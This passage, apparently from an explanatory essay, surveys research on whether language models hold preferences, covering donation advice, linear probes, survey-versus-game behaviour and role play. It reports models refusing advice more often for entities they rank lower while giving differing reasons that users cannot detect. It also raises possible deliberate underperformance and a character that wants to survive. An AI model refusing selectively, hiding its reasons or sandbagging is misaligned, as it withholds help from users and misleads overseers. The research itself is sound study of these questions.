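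The experiment does not fully support the post's conclusion that seemingly misaligned preferences of this kind are likely not a safety concern. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models available, and a ranking could affect people without making a model work harder, for example by influencing its advice.

### Advice, refusals and performance

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute tested for that kind of influence. They paired each of 72 entities that could receive donations with every other and asked five unnamed frontier models which one in each pair they preferred. They also asked each model to rank 36 of the entities directly. The two methods gave similar rankings, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order.

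In separate conversations, the models then advised users on which of two entities to donate to. The rankings from this advice had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 with the models' stated preferences. When a user had $100,000 to divide among the 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The prompts contained no instruction for the models to act on their own preferences, but the question about pairs described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged them to do so.

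All five models also refused more often to give donation advice about entities they ranked lower. When three of the models refused to advise on one of their favourite entities, they said the choice was a personal decision 96% to 99% of the time. For their least favourite entities, they gave that reason only 51% to 61% of the time and appealed to neutrality more often. A user who saw a single refusal could not tell that it depended partly on the model's ranking.

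The rankings predicted task performance much less well. Slama and colleagues gave the models BoolQ, a reading comprehension test, and told them that correct answers would earn a donation for a particular entity. Two models did slightly better when the donation would go to an entity they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no reliable difference. In one of the two that did better, accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.5%, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The team found no effect on longer tasks that involved software tools, but it used only ten entities for these and could have missed a small effect.

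The weak results on BoolQ may partly reflect the choice of task. Zhou and Ackerman originally planned to use standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, but dropped them because even a forceful instruction to try hard did not improve the scores. If models already do their best on questions with definite answers, working for an entity they prefer can't raise their scores much. They could still do worse on purpose for entities they dislike, but there was little sign of that here.

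Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations for the difference between advice and performance. Training that rewards helpfulness may suppress the preferences whenever the model is doing a task for a user, in which case they could reappear in a model with less of this training. Or the rankings may reflect associations learned from text, such as between a charity's name and praise for it, which affect what the model says about the charity but not how hard the model works. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also minimised the models' reasoning, so it mostly measured their immediate responses.

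Donation advice is also very close to the original question. A model that considers one charity more effective than another may name it both when asked which it prefers and when asked where to give. That judgement would explain both answers, so the preference need not cause the advice. Whether it does hardly matters on Dennett's view, since attributing the ranking still predicts the advice. It matters a great deal on Hausman's view, though the judgement might itself be part of the evaluation he calls a preference.

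### Evidence from inside the model

Mazeika and colleagues looked for an internal ranking using *linear probes*. As a language model processes a description of an outcome, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. The researchers adjusted the weights so that the totals gave each outcome a mean and a variance, which they used to predict the model's choices.

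The best probe did little better than chance on a Llama model with about a billion parameters, but on one with 70 billion it predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the answers. So a simple calculation can recover the larger model's ranking from its activations.

This is only half of the evidence that Hausman's view requires. Suppose the robot's memory contained the number of intact vases in every outcome, and the robot happened to rank outcomes in that order. A probe could recover the ranking from those numbers even if the robot chose by some other method. Similarly, a large model represents many facts about an outcome, such as how many people it saves and how pleasant it sounds, and a probe might combine these into a score that the model never uses. Researchers can test whether the model uses the score by changing the activations that the probe reads. If raising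 an outcome's score makes the model choose the outcome more often, the representation probably influences the choice. If it also makes the model write better essays to obtain that outcome, this would be good evidence that the outcome motivates the model.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the rankings applied to open-ended questions. For instance, they asked a model which painting it would save from a fire, without giving it two options to choose from, and looked up the fitted utility of the painting it named. Larger models were more likely to choose the option with the highest utility. The small Llama model chose it 36.6% of the time before they trained it to match a simulated assembly and 30.0% afterwards. In this test, too, the models only said what they would do.

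In another test, larger models tended to rate a state more highly if it was likely to lead to other states they rated highly. They therefore seem to value some outcomes as means to others when they answer questions. That makes the failure of Zhou and Ackerman's promises more puzzling, since those also offered the models a means to an outcome they ranked highly. However, the two tests used different models, so the comparison is tentative.

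### Surveys and games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compares what Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B choose in surveys with how they play games. The surveys contained 15 sets of choices, many of them standard in behavioural economics, such as how to divide money between oneself and someone else. The games involved contributing to a shared fund, contributing enough to prevent a possible loss, and using a shared resource without exhausting it. In each game, the language model played against a simple program whose rules it knew.

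Abels and colleagues described both sets of choices with the same utility function:

U = m × [(1 − a) × own money + a × other player's money] − e × |difference in money| + n × environmental benefit

The weights *m*, *e* and *n* represent how much the agent cares about money, equality and the environment, and *a* represents how much of its concern for money is for the other player.

Suppose a model can contribute a token to the shared fund, which returns 0.6 tokens to each player. Contributing costs the model 0.4 tokens and gives the other player 0.6. If a is 0.5, the part of the formula in brackets rises by

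0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1,

so a model that considered only this part would contribute. If a is 0, the same part falls by 0.4, and the model would keep the token.

All three models had values of *a* close to 0.5 in the surveys and close to zero in the games. They also gave less weight to the environment in the games. These differences affected what the models did. In the final round of every game, each model's choices earned it more money than its survey answers predicted.

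A model that contributes little may not care about the other player, or it may have failed to plan ahead. Abels and colleagues therefore fitted the models' preferences together with a tendency to plan only one step ahead, a tendency to repeat earlier actions, and a rate of random choices. Poor planning can't explain why the models earned more in the final round than their survey answers predicted, because by then there is nothing left to plan for.

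A utility function fitted to one game, together with the fitted tendencies, helped to predict the models' choices in the others, so their choices seem to follow a fairly stable pattern across games. The models may give survey answers that sound decent, or the word "tokens" and the structure of a game may lead them to play to win. In either case, a single ranking fitted to the surveys would mislead someone trying to predict how these models would divide resources in a game.

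On the revealed preference view, we could say the models have two sets of preferences, one for each context. We could also keep a single ranking by treating money in a survey and tokens in a game as different outcomes. But, as with the Allais choices, we would then need an independent reason to think the models care about the difference.

### Preferences of a character

Another possible explanation of why a model's preferences vary is that the model is playing a character, as an actor plays Lady Macbeth. *Role play with large language models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, proposes thinking of chatbots this way. A language model learns to continue text by many different people, and further training and instructions lead it to play a helpful assistant. On this view, a fitted ranking describes the assistant character's preferences, while the underlying model may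 have none of its own.

"Role play with large language models" describes a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it until the player gives up. If we rerun the final answer several times, the chatbot may reveal a different object each time, always one that fits the earlier answers. A person would normally have chosen an object at the start, but the chatbot didn't need to choose one until it had to name it. Before that, its answers were consistent with several characters who were thinking of different things. A model's answer about two outcomes could likewise create a preference that did not exist before the question. If fresh copies almost always give the same answer, however, the assistant character probably has a quite definite preference between those outcomes.

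The results of Abels and colleagues partly support this view. They gave the models 24 sets of priorities in ordinary language, such as caring only about the environment, and the fitted preferences broadly followed the instructions, with correlations of 0.83 in the surveys and 0.87 to 0.92 in the games. But the models did not follow every set of priorities equally well. When told to care only about the environment, which corresponds to a weight of 1, they averaged 0.985 in the game about preventing a loss and only 0.423 in the game about a shared resource. Slama and colleagues also cite work by Lee and colleagues in which models' values stayed stable under a variety of personas, so changing those values may require instructions that state what to value.

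Preferences can cause harm even if they belong to a character the model is playing. A language model with access to a bank account can move real money while playing a thief. Shanahan and colleagues make a similar point about a chatbot that plays a character who wants to survive. To predict what the system will do, it may be enough to know which character it will play and what that character wants.

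If the preferences belong to the assistant character rather than the model, a long conversation or new instructions could replace them, and a ranking measured under one prompt may not apply under another. Evidence from probes is also harder to interpret. To write convincing dialogue for a character, a model has to represent what the character wants, so a probe might find that representation instead of anything the model itself wants. One test would be to ask the model to predict a stranger's choices and see whether the same activations then follow the stranger's ranking. If they did, they would probably represent the preferences of whoever the model was writing about.

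Dennett's view may not give a single answer about whether a fitted ranking is the model's own preference. The interpretations "a model that prefers saving lives" and "a model playing an assistant that prefers saving lives" can predict the same behaviour as long as the model stays in that role. On that view, if they predict equally well in every situation, there is no further fact about which is correct. But their predictions should differ when someone gives the model another role, and we can then compare them.

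### Preferences built from values and reasons

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether preferences are the right place to start. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and that a ranking leaves most of these out. They mainly discuss human preferences and how AI systems should respond to them, but their argument also applies to fitted rankings.

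Suppose two people prefer C (no coffee, vase whole) to B (coffee, vase broken). One thinks the vase is beautiful, and the other doesn't want to break something that belongs to a colleague. They have the same ranking, so the same utility function would describe them equally well. But if the colleague says she hates the vase and would be glad if it broke, only the second person has a reason to change their preference. To predict that change, we need to know why each person prefers C, and the utility function doesn't include this.

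Values can also fail to determine a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people may hold values they cannot measure on a common scale. This is one way preferential gaps can arise, and a forced-choice question would hide them. They propose aligning an AI assistant with norms that suit its role and that the people it affects could agree on, instead of with anyone's preferences.

Constructed preferences can still be real. Someone may build a firm preference about where to live from considerations about work, family and money, and then act on it for years. Hausman's view requires preferences to cause actions, and preferences that are not basic can do that. He also regards preferences as the result of evaluating alternatives in light of what matters to the agent. However, we can't expect a constructed ranking to stay the same when the reasons behind it change, which limits what we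 can infer from it.

Researchers could test whether a language model's ranking responds to reasons by telling the model, in the donation experiment, that its favourite charity had wasted most of its money. If the model then ranked the charity lower, stopped recommending it and gave the waste as its reason for both changes, a concern for doing good with donations would predict its behaviour better than the original ranking. If it stopped recommending the charity but didn't lower its ranking, its stated preference may have reflected little more than a liking for the charity's name.
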